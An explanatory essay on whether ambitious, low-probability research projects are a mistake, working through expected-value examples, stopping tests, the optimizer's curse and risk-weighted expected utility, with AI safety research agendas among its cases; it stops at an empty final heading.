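# Risk-taking in research: whether aiming very high is a mistake

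## What makes a research goal ambitious, and what can go wrong with it

Risk-taking in research is the choice of projects that may well fail, usually because success would be very valuable. It is a topic in decision theory, which studies how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, and in the philosophy and economics of science, where the usual worry is that scientists take too few risks. In *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, the economists Franzoni and Stephan (2021) collect scholars' explanations for this: the rewards of risky work come late, short-term jobs discourage it, and the reviewers who advise funding agencies focus too much on what might go wrong. Some people have the opposite worry, especially in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious damage. Some researchers there think that colleagues spent years on goals too ambitious to achieve, while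 smaller and more useful work went undone.

A research agenda is a set of projects over several years that serve one goal. Goals differ in their probability of success, which is the chance that the researcher reaches them, and in the value of reaching them. An ambitious goal has a low probability of success and a very large value if reached, while a modest goal has a high probability of success and a limited value. These definitions leave out two kinds of goal. A goal that is both likely to be reached and enormously valuable is a lucky find, and is obviously worth pursuing. The philosopher O'Connor (2019), who draws a similar line between risky and conservative science in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, remarks that unlikely successes of little value interest no one.

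Several of the disputed cases come from AI safety. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Agent foundations is mathematical research on what goal-directed reasoning is, and its practitioners hope it will support alignment. In the forum post *My research agenda in agent foundations*, one of them calls it the best chance he sees, but he doesn't claim that there is probably enough time left for it. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) wants that explanation to be complete. He concedes that this may be impossible, but defends the attempt as a big bet with a big payoff.

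### A researcher with five years

Suppose a researcher has five years and two possible plans. The modest plan is five one-year projects, each with an 80% chance of yielding 1 unit of value and otherwise yielding nothing. The ambitious plan is a single five-year project with a 5% chance of yielding 60 units and otherwise yielding nothing. Value here means whatever the researcher thinks research is good for, measured in the same arbitrary unit for both plans.

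The expected value of a plan is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. One modest project has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so five of them have a total of 4.0. The ambitious project has an expected value of 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 0 = 3.0. An expected value is an average over many imagined repetitions and need not be a possible result. The ambitious project yields either 60 units or 0, although its expected value is 3.

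Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around the expected value. It is the average squared distance from the expected value, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For the ambitious plan this gives 0.95 × 3² + 0.05 × 57² = 171. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 13.1 here, and is in the same units as the value itself. A single modest project has a variance of 0.16. If the five projects succeed or fail independently, their variances add up to 0.8, and the standard deviation of the whole plan is about 0.9.

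| Plan | Possible results | Expected value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest: five one-year projects | 0 to 5 units | 4.0 | about 0.9 |
| Ambitious: one five-year project | 0 or 60 units | 3.0 | about 13.1 |

So the ambitious plan is riskier than the modest plan, and it is also worse, at least if expected value is the right standard, but it is not worse because it is riskier. Suppose the researcher could also take a dull commission that yields exactly 3 units for certain. Its standard deviation is zero, yet it falls short of the modest plan by 1 unit, just as the ambitious plan does. The spread of outcomes therefore cannot be what produces the shortfall. The ambitious plan is worse because 60 units is too small a prize at those odds, given what else the researcher could do with the five years. Somebody who rejects the plan "because it is so risky" may have reached the right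 answer, but for a different reason that would need its own defence.

These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. In finance, an analyst can estimate the spread of an asset's returns from its past prices. Franzoni and Stephan point out that research projects can be unique and that many failed attempts go unpublished, so the record lacks many of the failures needed to estimate the odds of failing. When nobody can responsibly estimate the chances, they call this ambiguity or radical uncertainty and treat it separately from high risk.

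One can judge a choice ex ante, by what the chooser could know at the time, or ex post, by how things turned out. In the example, the two judgements differ. The modest plan yields nothing about once in 3,000 tries. The ambitious plan succeeds once in twenty tries, and then yields twelve times the most that the modest plan could. If twenty researchers take the ambitious plan, on average one will succeed and seem afterwards to have rare judgement. The other nineteen made the same choice, so ex ante hers was no better than theirs.

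### Ambition, novelty, difficulty, duration and vagueness

The chance of success is so hard to measure that people tend to judge ambition by something easier to see, most often novelty. Judge, Lipartito and Casini (2018), in *On choosing meaningful research projects in the natural sciences*, tell young scientists to judge whether a project is genuinely risky by asking what is new in it. An OECD paper, *Quantitative indicators for high-risk/high-reward research*, describes high-risk/high-reward research as unusually novel, basic and general, and connects these features with long time horizons. These features may be decent statistical signs of ambition, but a project can have any one of them without being ambitious at all.

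Take novelty. A herpetologist who documents a newly found species of newt, to borrow one of O'Connor's examples of conservative work, reports facts that no one has reported before, at little risk of coming back with nothing. The opposite case is at least as instructive. Franzoni (2023), in *Funding risky research*, observes that many risky lines of research are old, and are risky precisely because so many attempts have failed. James Allison had spent most of his career on antibodies that block CTLA-4, a molecule that restrains the immune system, in the hope of turning the immune response against cancer. By the mid-2000s cancer vaccines had shown very little effect, several antibodies of another kind had caused serious and sometimes life-threatening reactions, and pharmaceutical companies had lost interest in the whole approach. Allison carried on with a small biotechnology firm. The American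 regulator approved the resulting drug in 2011, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. Franzoni and Stephan use the case to show that persisting can be the risky course and changing direction the safe one. (The prize does not tell us what his odds were when he persisted; that would be an ex post answer to an ex ante question.)

Difficulty depends on how much the work demands of the people who do it. A Cochrane review, which gathers the studies of one medical treatment and tests their results together, demands rigorous methods and a lot of labour. Yet Franzoni and Stephan say that a researcher who takes one on has no doubt she can finish and publish it, so difficult work can have a nearly certain outcome. "Difficult" can also mean "unlikely to succeed", but that meaning only repeats half of the definition of ambition.

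A long project can still be likely to succeed. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the aim of sequencing some 3 billion base pairs in 15 years. According to Franzoni and Stephan, the techniques available at the start were already enough to ensure eventual success, and the open question was how long it would take. A working draft was ready within ten years. The project was large and valuable, but it was not ambitious in the sense defined above, because its chance of success was high. By contrast, a mathematician who spends one weekend on a famous open conjecture has an ambitious goal and a very short project.

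Vague goals raise a different problem, because a goal is neither ambitious nor modest until someone specifies what would count as reaching it. Judge and colleagues imagine astronomers who ask for time on a radio telescope to find something that no one else has found. The observing might be routine and take a week, and the chance of finding something might be rather good. But the astronomers haven't said which findings would count as success, so no one can assign the goal a probability or a value. Judge and colleagues defend such "fishing expeditions", citing Darwin's voyage on the *Beagle*, and the vagueness of their goals is not an argument against them. The phrase "ambitious interpretability" presents the same difficulty, since researchers dispute what it means.

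### What can go wrong

The most obvious thing that can go wrong is that the researcher does not reach the goal. Franzoni and Stephan distinguish two sources of doubt about this. The method may not work, or it may work but what the researcher is looking for may not be there to find. Their main example is IceCube, a detector under the South Pole for neutrinos, particles that almost always pass straight through the Earth. The physicists needed ice without bubbles, which their proposal assumed they would find about 500 metres down. They were wrong by roughly 1,000 metres, which was a failure of method. Even with a perfect instrument, they would still have depended on distant cataclysms to produce neutrinos that reached the detector.

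The same episode shows that a project can miss its goal and still produce something useful. The team's instruments were stuck in ice that was too shallow, but the team realised that they had built an extremely sensitive supernova detector, and glaciologists learned something about deep ice from the drilling. The five-year example ignores such by-products. If a failed five-year project reliably produced by-products worth 1 unit, the ambitious plan would have an expected value of 3.95, nearly as much as the modest one. This is a reason to favour some ambitious projects, but only when by-products are likely in advance and don't depend merely on somebody's skill at finding them afterwards.

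An ambitious project can also take years. Franzoni and Stephan argue that time and money spent on research are participation costs, like the price of a lottery ticket, and should not be confused with losses that the research itself causes. The distinction is sound, but five years is a large part of a career. The researcher gives up the best alternative use of those years, which economists call the opportunity cost. In the example, this is the modest plan, worth 4.0. Comparing the ambitious plan's 3.0 with 4.0 already accounts for that cost, so subtracting the lost years from the ambitious plan first would count them twice. A researcher can limit the time she loses by adopting a stopping test, which is a result named in advance that would lead her to give the project up.

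A researcher may also reach the goal and find that it no longer matters, because another team has published first or circumstances have changed. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists a line of work that starts from the worry that mechanistic interpretability assumes AI systems will go on running as linear algebra on graphics processors, when later systems might run on something else. Engineers working on those systems could then learn rather little from a complete account of today's networks. In the example, the 60 units must be an average that includes the possibility of an irrelevant success. If there were an even chance that success would prove irrelevant, a relevant success would have to be worth 120 units to keep the average at 60.

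Finally, the work may do harm. People use the word "risk" both for possible harm and for a wide spread of outcomes. Ethics boards that ask scientists to state the risks of a study mean possible harm. When the European Research Council promotes risky research, it means projects that might produce very good results or nothing. Franzoni and Stephan hold that harm is the exception in science and that most results have zero or positive value, although they note that one of IceCube's drillers was seriously injured. It is less clear whether AI safety fits that pattern. The forum post *Assessment of AI safety agendas* quotes the default figures for a large project against AI catastrophe in a cost-effectiveness model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation: a 97.3% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good and a 30% chance that it is bad. The overall chances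 are therefore about 1.9% for benefit and 0.8% for harm. These figures are placeholders for users to replace, not evidence that any actual project is harmful. But they describe a project that could do harm, which neither of the researcher's plans could.

Of these misfortunes, only harm necessarily leaves outsiders worse off. If the project fails, wastes its author's time, or proves irrelevant, people outside it may miss a benefit without losing anything they already had. A funder does lose money, though a funder who knew the odds accepted the risk willingly.

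### Risk, mistake and fault

Critics of ambitious research often confuse three charges. Calling a project risky describes the spread of its possible outcomes and is not in itself a criticism. Choosing the project was a mistake if, judged by some standard before the outcome was known, the researcher had a better option. Blaming the researcher is a judgment of her as a person, and depends on what she knew, how much care she took and what she owed to others.

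None of these charges establishes the next. By the standard of expected value, a researcher who takes the dull commission instead of the modest plan makes a mistake, though she runs no risk. A mistake also need not be anyone's fault. Judge and colleagues remark that most young researchers accept a prospective adviser's word about what to work on. Suppose an adviser tells a new student that the five-year project has a 10% chance of success, which would make it worth 6.0, but a search of the literature would have shown the chance to be 5%. If the student takes the project, she has chosen the worse plan when better information was within reach, but it would be harsh to blame a beginner for trusting her adviser. A researcher can also be at fault without making a mistake, for example if she picks the best project open to her but wrongs her funder by exaggerating its chances in the application.

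People discussing ambitious research can easily talk past one another, as happened in the replies to a short LessWrong post by the researcher Dan Braun. Braun thanks people who took up ambitious AI safety research that has not worked out. He includes work that many others could see at the time would lead nowhere, as long as it was not likely to be harmful, and he praises the courage of people who gave up money and recognition. A commenter wishes he had thanked people only for work that one is glad they pursued, at least judging by what was known beforehand. The commenter thinks mechanistic interpretability probably fails that test, because of what its researchers could have done instead. These positions are compatible, since Braun is defending people against blame, and one can admire somebody's courage while thinking that she chose the wrong project. A disagreement appears only in Braun's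 answer, where he guesses that he puts the expected value of ambitious work further above that of incremental work than the commenter does.

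## When the riskier project has the higher expected value

In the five-year example, the ambitious plan is worth 3.0 units on average and the modest plan 4.0. This ranking depends on four assumptions that often fail: success is worth 60 units, the researcher continues for five years whatever she learns along the way, small results are useful in themselves, and a failed attempt produces nothing of value. Changing any one of these can put the ambitious plan ahead, so a researcher who defends an ambitious project should be able to say which assumption is wrong in her case.

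### The size of the prize

The ambitious plan, whose success is worth 60 units, matches the modest plan's expected value of 4.0 if its chance of success is 4.0/60, or about 6.7%. The assumed chance of 5% is too low. At 5%, success would have to be worth 4.0/0.05 = 80 units for the plans to break even. Two people who disagree about the ambitious plan may disagree only about whether success is worth 60 or 80 units, and nobody can measure the value of research that precisely.

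There is some reason to think that the largest prizes are bigger than people imagine. The value of a result often depends on several factors that multiply, such as how many people use it, how much it helps each of them, and how long it stays in use. Suppose there are four factors, each equally likely to be 1 or 4, independently of the others. If they added up, the total would average 10 and could never exceed 16. Their product averages about 39 and can reach 256. Only one result in sixteen gets that far, but those results supply 16 of the 39 units in the average, or about 41%. Under addition, the best sixteenth of results would supply just 10%. A distribution is heavy-tailed when rare, very large values account for much of its average. (Statisticians reserve the term for distributions without an upper limit, which a product approaches as the number of factors grows.)

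The median product in this example is 16, less than half the average. A researcher who bases her calculation on the value of a typical success will therefore undervalue the ambitious plan. But because the factors are multiplied, a single one close to zero makes the whole product small, even if the others are large.

Modest projects can also produce rare, very valuable results. If each of the five modest projects also had a 1% chance of producing a result worth 60 units, the modest plan would gain 5 × 0.01 × 60 = 3.0 and be worth 7.0 in all. Even if a few results account for most of the value of science, a defender of the ambitious plan still has to show that its one project is more likely to produce such a result than five modest ones combined.

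### Stopping early

Few researchers have to commit to a full five years in advance. Suppose the researcher uses a test at the end of the first year to decide whether to stop. The test ends 80% of the attempts that would have failed and none that would have succeeded, and she spends any years it frees on modest projects.

Of every 100 attempts, 95 would fail, and the test ends 76 of these after one year. The other 24 attempts run for the full five years, and 5 of them succeed. The average time spent on the ambitious project is therefore 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 5 = 1.96 years. That leaves 3.04 years for modest projects, which add about 2.4 units at 0.8 units a year. The prize still contributes 0.05 × 60 = 3.0 units, because the test never stops an attempt that would succeed. The ambitious plan now yields about 5.4 units in total, comfortably more than the modest plan.

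The break-even chance falls as well. If the chance of success is *p*, the plan is worth 60*p* from the prize plus (1 − *p*) × 0.8 × 4 × 0.8 from the freed years, or 60*p* + 2.56(1 − *p*). This equals 4.0 when *p* is about 2.5%. A doomed attempt now loses 1.44 units on average, rather than 4.0. She loses 0.8 by giving up the modest project in the first year, and an average of 0.64 from the one-in-five risk that the test misses the problem and she loses the other four years.

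A researcher who follows this plan will abandon the project within a year about three times out of four, but she uses that year to learn whether it is worth continuing. If the project passes the test, its chance of success rises from 5% to 5/24, or 21%, and four more years on it have an expected value of 12.5 units, compared with 3.2 for four modest projects. In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, the economists Roberts and Weitzman (1981) concluded more generally that funders deciding which projects to start have to account for later opportunities to review and stop them.

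The gain depends on having something to fall back on, and is easy to credit to the wrong project. Mandler (2017), in *Pure advantage of risk*, notes that when a firm's risky technology fails and the firm resorts to an older one, the owner of the older technology gets the benefit. Likewise, 2.4 of the researcher's 5.4 units would appear in her record as modest work. Anyone who judged the ambitious plan by its breakthroughs alone would count only 3.0 units and conclude that she should not have attempted it.

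A fallback can even make it sensible to try the option with the lower expected value first. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) considers a searcher who wants the best of several options and pays a fee to learn what each is worth. Each option has a reservation price, the amount she would need to have already to be indifferent between examining that option and stopping. She examines the option with the highest reservation price first. Suppose a safe option pays 10 for certain, a risky one pays 60 with a 10% chance, and each costs 1 to examine. Taken alone, the safe option is worth 9 and the risky one 5. But their reservation prices are 9 and 50, so she should examine the risky one first. If it fails, she turns to the safe one, and the whole search has an expected value of 13.1. This only works if the safe option is still available after the risky one fails.

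The riskier project's advantage depends on the test coming early. If the same test came after four years, the freed time would add only about 0.6 units, for a total of 3.6, and the modest plan would again have the higher expected value. With a 5% chance of success, the test has to come within about three years and four months for the riskier project to come out ahead. Consistent with this, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), recommends ordering tasks by how much information they yield per unit of time rather than simply doing the easiest first. If an ambitious proof needs three years of routine lemmas and one doubtful step that takes a few months to check, the doubtful step should come first.

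#### Whether the test can be trusted

The assumed test never ends an attempt that would have succeeded, but real failures are harder to interpret. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the economist Wu (2026) models someone who must invent approaches to a problem without knowing which approaches are sound or how hard the problem is. Failure may mean that the approach is bad, or that it is sound but the problem is hard.

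Suppose each approach to a problem has a 50% chance of being sound, and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard. A year's work on a sound approach succeeds 80% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% if it is hard. Work on an unsound approach never succeeds. After one failed year, the chance that the approach is sound falls to about 35%, while the chance that the problem is hard rises to 61%. If the researcher then spends a year on a second approach and it fails too, the problem is even more likely to be hard. This makes the first failure weaker evidence against the first approach, so its chance of being sound rises to about 39%. For this reason, a researcher following the best policy in Wu's model sometimes returns to abandoned approaches, which would never happen if the difficulty were known.

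Ending promising work by mistake lowers the ambitious plan's expected value, but in the example the plan stays ahead until the test wrongly ends about half of the attempts that would have succeeded. The test can also be much less sensitive than assumed. If it never ends an attempt that would have succeeded, it needs to catch only about a third of the doomed ones for the plan to stay ahead.

Sometimes no informative test exists, and the researcher can only set a time limit. INSEAD Knowledge's *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project* reports a model by McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler in which the researcher cannot tell how close she is to finishing. If her chance of success is below about 50%, it hardly affects the best time to give up. That time depends mainly on how fast she finds new projects and how fast she usually completes the ones that work. A researcher who can't say whether her chance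 is 3% or 10% may therefore still be able to choose a sensible date for quitting, although she needs to estimate that chance when deciding whether to start.

She also has to act on the test result. Long points out in *For project managers, fewer reviews might yield timelier decisions* that people tend to put off abandoning projects, partly because of what they have already invested. If she ignores the result, she is back to the original plan and its 3.0 units, and she must act on it at least 41% of the time for the ambitious plan to break even. In *5 tips for making smart decisions on research projects*, the drug company Novartis advises teams to agree, before they begin a project, on an experiment whose failure would mean moving on.

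Another solution is to let someone else decide whether a project should continue. ARPA-E, an agency of the US Department of Energy, funds risky energy technology. According to the National Academies, its programme directors' duties include recommending an end to projects that fall short. Using the agency's internal data, *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff had cut back produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. That would be expected if staff picked out the weak projects, though the cuts themselves may also do some damage.

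### Results that count only above a threshold

The modest plan has an expected value of 4.0 units only if five small results are worth five times as much as one. Suppose instead that the payoff has a threshold, and nothing below 10 units counts. The modest plan can yield at most 5, so it has no chance of reaching the threshold, while the ambitious plan has a 5% chance. Analytis, Wu and Gelastopoulos (2019) call tasks of this kind, such as applying for a research grant, "make-or-break", and contrast them with safe tasks, in which the outcome follows performance more predictably.

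The assumption that work below the threshold has no value is reasonable when the intended use needs the complete result. A heat shield that fails four-fifths of the way through re-entry does not save the crew. The assumption is wrong when other people can use parts of the work. For example, a proof with a missing step does not settle the conjecture, but its finished lemmas may settle other questions.

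The position of the threshold also matters. If it were 4 units, the modest plan would reach it 74% of the time, since it would need only four successes out of five. So a defender of the ambitious plan has to show both that small results are useless on their own and that the modest projects can't add up to enough.

Whether modest successes can add up to the threshold may depend on other people. Suppose the threshold applies to the combined output of three researchers. If each takes the modest plan, they complete fifteen projects, and the chance that at least ten succeed is about 94%. If all three take the ambitious plan, with independent chances, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 14%. A single researcher could not reach the threshold with the modest plan, but for the group it is much the better choice. Researchers in AI alignment disagree about which of these situations they are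 in.

### By-products of failed attempts

If a failed attempt reliably leaves by-products worth 1 unit, the break-even chance of success without a stopping test drops from 6.7% to 5.1%. By-products worth slightly more than 1 unit would put the ambitious plan ahead at a 5% chance. Some by-products are physical, such as the supernova detector that the IceCube team found it had built. Information is a more dependable by-product, because even a complete failure can show which attempts to avoid.

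In *Exploit or Explore?* (2022), the economist Zhuo measured the value of such information in large laboratories that worked out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The US National Institutes of Health funded the work through a $1.3 billion programme between 2000 and 2015. About 98% of the experimental trials failed. The laboratories recorded the result of each trial and trained machine-learning models on these results to predict which trials would succeed. They could therefore use a trial on a protein that already looked promising, or on one they knew little about in order to learn more. They often did the latter, as 71% of the proteins received only one trial.

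Zhuo described these choices with a rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each trial's expected payoff, and then simulated laboratories that did not explore. Those laboratories would have published 51% fewer structures and received 57% fewer citations. These figures depend on the model, but it reproduced the laboratories' actual output to within 10%.

It is hard to apply this result to the five-year plan. The four largest laboratories averaged 35 trials a day each, so a lesson from one failure could improve many later choices. A researcher who fails after five years has far fewer choices left to improve, so most of the benefit has to go to other people, who will not get it if the failure goes unpublished. The laboratories in Zhuo's study were also exploring proteins they knew little about, which is different from pursuing goals they were unlikely to reach. Her study supports making many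 small attempts and keeping good records of them much more than it supports making a single large attempt.

### What a deadline changes

Sometimes a result is useful only if it arrives by a certain date. One of the researchers who wrote the agent foundations agenda worried about such a deadline, and would not claim that there was probably enough time left. Suppose there is an even chance that the deadline falls at the end of the third year or that there is no deadline, and a researcher doesn't know in advance which is true.

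An uncertain deadline lowers the value of the ambitious project most. That project takes five years, so half of its possible successes come too late, and the plan without a test is worth 1.5. The modest plan loses only its last two projects, and only half the time, so it is still worth 3.2. The break-even chance therefore rises from 6.7% to 10.7%. If value is a product of factors, a deadline that is merely close also lowers value, because one of the factors is how long people can use a result.

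Stopping early gives some protection, because abandoning the attempt leaves time for modest work before the deadline. With the first-year test, the ambitious plan is worth about 3.3, barely more than the modest plan. A deadline can also change which approach a researcher should take up next. Wu cites a model by Carnehl and Schneider in which a researcher short of time returns to her first approach, since she may not find a new one in time.

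| Version of the ambitious plan | Expected value at a 5% chance | Modest plan | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.7% |
| No test, 1 unit of by-products after failure | 3.95 | 4.0 | 5.1% |
| Test after one year | 5.4 | 4.0 | 2.5% |
| No test, possible deadline | 1.5 | 3.2 | 10.7% |
| Test after one year, possible deadline | 3.3 | 3.2 | 4.6% |

When success depends on reaching a threshold, a deadline can rule out modest work too, because small results take time to accumulate. Three researchers on the modest plan can finish at most nine projects in three years, one short of the threshold of 10. If the deadline falls then, they have no chance of reaching the threshold, and neither does a five-year project. Some by-products, such as a new detector, are useful straight away, but knowing that an approach is a dead end helps only if there is still time to try another.

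### Why the best-looking project is probably overrated

The main objection to relying on these calculations is that they all use guesses. The 80% chance for a modest project may come from experience with many similar projects, but the ambitious project's 5% and 60 units usually don't. Guesses can be too low as well as too high, but Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The optimizer’s curse* that these errors do not cancel out for an option chosen because its estimate is the highest.

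Suppose the researcher has three ambitious ideas. Each would take five years, has a 5% chance of working, and would yield 60 units if it did. She doesn't know the true chance, so for each idea she guesses 2%, 5% or 8%, with equal probability and independently of the others. Her guesses are unbiased, since on average they equal the true 5%, but she considers only the idea with the highest guess. Of the 27 equally likely combinations of guesses, the highest guess is 8% in 19, 5% in 7 and 2% in 1. Its average is therefore (19 × 8 + 7 × 5 + 1 × 2)/27 = 7%.

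She therefore expects the chosen idea to be worth 4.2 units on average, when it is worth 3.0. In 19 of 27 cases (70%), her highest guess is above the break-even chance of 6.7%, and she gives up a modest plan worth 4.0 for an ambitious one worth 3.0. Picking the highest of several honest guesses is enough to cause this mistake, even if she is neither vain nor careless.

More options make the problem worse. If every option has the same true value and the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With thirty options the figure is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The overestimate shrinks when some options really are much better than others, because errors then have less effect on which option ranks highest. It shrinks more slowly than the original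 paper stated. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54. At two standard deviations apart, it rose from 0.05 to 0.21.

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have believed before making it. For a research project this prior belief can be a base rate, the share of similar projects that succeed. If both the true chances and the errors follow normal distributions, which is only a rough approximation for small probabilities, the corrected estimate is a weighted average:

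corrected estimate = *w* × own guess + (1 − *w*) × base rate

The weight *w* is the variance of the true chances among similar projects, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the researcher's errors. Suppose the base rate is 3% and her guess is 8%. If the two variances are equal, *w* is one half and the corrected estimate is 5.5%. If the standard deviation of her errors is twice that of the true chances, *w* is one fifth and the corrected estimate is 4%. Her original guess of 8% was high enough to justify the ambitious plan even without a stopping test. Neither corrected estimate is, but both are well above the 2.5% she needs if she has the test and no deadline.

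When all the estimates are equally unreliable and share the same base rate, the correction lowers them without changing their order. It can change the order when some estimates are much less reliable than others, as is usual when an ambitious project competes with modest ones. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an accurate label that reads 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are very unreliable, and the highest reads 60. Somebody who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box holds.

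The correction works best where there are plenty of past results. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, apply a version of it at Meta, which runs randomised experiments on possible product changes and launches the ones that look best. The measured effects of the launched changes tend to be too high, especially when the evidence is weak. Pulling the estimates toward a prior based on the data reduced this bias in simulations and in tests at the company. A field that starts a handful of five-year projects has far less data to use.

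To make this correction, the researcher needs a base rate and a measure of her own unreliability, and both may be guesses too. The new estimates allow for the way she selected the project, which the old ones did not, so another commenter on the same post is too dismissive in complaining that the correction merely replaces one batch of estimates with another. But the new estimates are only as good as the prior behind them. In a passage about donors who choose charities by rough estimates of expected value, *The best cause will disappoint you* accepts that such estimates need adjusting toward a prior but doubts that a formal calculation can often do this reasonably. The researcher can still ask how large an error it would take to change her conclusion.

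With the first-year test and no deadline, the ambitious plan loses its whole advantage if the 5% is twice the true chance. At a true chance of 2.5%, the prize contributes 1.5 units and the freed years about 2.5, for a total of 4.0. Overestimating the prize has the same effect as overestimating the chance, and the two errors multiply, so if she overestimates each by half, their product is 2.25 times its true value. With the possible deadline, the break-even chance is 4.6%, so a guess only a tenth too high is enough to reverse the ranking. In the example of the three ideas, choosing the one with the highest honest guess led to an average overestimate of 40%. An error of that size would leave the ambitious plan ahead if there were no deadline, but behind if there might be one.

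## Whether it is reasonable to prefer the safer project

Suppose the researcher has corrected her estimates and still finds the ambitious plan better on average. If its prize is 100 units instead of 60, its expected value without a test or a deadline is 5.0, against 4.0 for the modest plan. She accepts both figures but chooses the modest plan because she wants to be fairly sure of achieving something. She has made a mistake by the standard of expected value. Philosophers disagree about whether that standard is right, and the answer may depend on who stands to gain or lose.

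### Her own career and the good of others

Economists call her preference risk aversion, which means preferring a certain amount of something to a gamble that yields the same amount on average. The usual explanation is diminishing returns, and it fits careers well. A first important result may get the researcher a permanent job, while a tenth adds little to her salary or reputation. Suppose the benefit to her career is the square root of the units her research yields. Success with the ambitious plan then benefits her by 10 rather than 100, so a 5% chance of it is worth 0.5, while the modest plan is worth about 2.0. If nothing but her career were at stake, she would be right to choose the modest plan. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, allows for this because it averages utility, or how much each outcome matters to the chooser, rather than the raw quantity.

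That reasoning doesn't apply to the good she does for others. Wilkinson (*In defense of fanaticism*, 2020) grants that a first dollar or apple can be worth far more than a hundredth, but thinks it incoherent to say this of moral value itself. If research saves a hundred lives, the hundredth person has as much to lose as the first. Practical returns may still diminish, since a second cure for the same disease helps fewer people. But the researcher should already have allowed for that when she valued the prize at 100 units, so discounting the prize again would count the diminishing returns twice. Her estimates should also already account for the later work she could not do if a failure ended her career.

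Even if extra good matters less in a world that already has a lot of it, her choice would hardly change, because her contribution is small compared with the total. If the world already contains 10,000 units of good and the importance of the total is its square root, the ambitious plan adds about 0.0249 on average and the modest plan 0.0200, which is still a ratio of almost exactly five to four.

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, also separates choices that affect oneself from choices that affect others. He argues that when other people's welfare is at stake, one should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare. Anyone who disagrees has to defend an aversion to risk as such, which diminishing returns cannot explain.

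### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak gives the best-known defence of preferring the safer project. Buchak (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, introduces the problem with the choice of whether to try for the work you love when failure would leave you struggling financially. In her view, two people can agree about the value and probability of every outcome and still reasonably choose differently, because one of them cares more about what happens if things go badly.

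To calculate risk-weighted expected utility (REU), list the possible outcomes from worst to best, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. Start with the utility of the worst one, which the chooser is sure to get at least. Then add each step up to the next outcome, weighted according to the chance of getting that far:

REU = *u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*P*₂)[*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*P*ₙ)[*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)]

Here *u* is utility and *P*ᵢ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as *x*ᵢ. The risk function *r* turns probabilities into weights. It never decreases, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an improvement that comes only when things go well gets less weight than its probability.

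Let each unit of value count as one unit of utility, and use *r*(*p*) = *p*². The ambitious plan has one step, from 0 to 100, with a probability of 5%, so its REU is 0.05² × 100 = 0.25. The modest plan has five steps of one unit each:

| Number of successes | Chance of at least this many | Weight (chance squared) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 0.999 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.987 |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.888 |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.544 |
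| 5 | 32.8% | 0.107 |

The modest plan's REU is about 3.5, fourteen times the ambitious plan's. The ambitious plan's prize would have to be about 1,410 units for the two to tie. Even the first-year stopping test, which raises the ambitious plan's expected value to 7.4, raises its REU only to 2.1. Squaring is a severe risk function, but the modest plan is already slightly ahead under the much milder *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.08.

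One standard objection to preferring the safer project is that, over enough independent choices, someone who maximises expected value will almost certainly do better than someone who avoids risk. But a career has too few projects for this to apply. A researcher who spent thirty years on six projects like the ambitious one would have a 74% chance of never succeeding. Wilkinson attributes a similar reply to the philosopher Bradley Monton and finds it plausible for choices about one's own life, but less persuasive in ethics, where total value depends on the choices of a great many people.

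Another objection, which Wilkinson credits to Ray Briggs, is that a risk-averse person may judge a series of choices differently from each choice in it. Suppose that in each of three years the researcher can have 1 unit for certain or a 50% chance of 3 units. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the gamble has an REU of 0.75, so she refuses it every year and ends with 3 units. But all three gambles together have an REU of about 3.1, so by her own standard she should have taken them all. A defender can answer that she should judge the series as a whole if she knows it is coming. This is sensible, but the right choice then depends on whether she counts a project, a career or a whole field as the series, and the theory doesn't settle that.

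Snowden objects that a giver should not apply her own caution to other people's welfare. Buchak considers three possibilities: givers should use their own attitude to risk, they should use the attitude of the people they want to help, or some attitude is objectively correct. Since many people dislike risk, she expects several of these possibilities to favor caution. In a July 2026 talk, Buchak (2026) argued that taking a risk for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst-off people may therefore have a reason to give extra weight to the worst possible outcomes, though the analogy is open to dispute.

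### When caution favours the ambitious project

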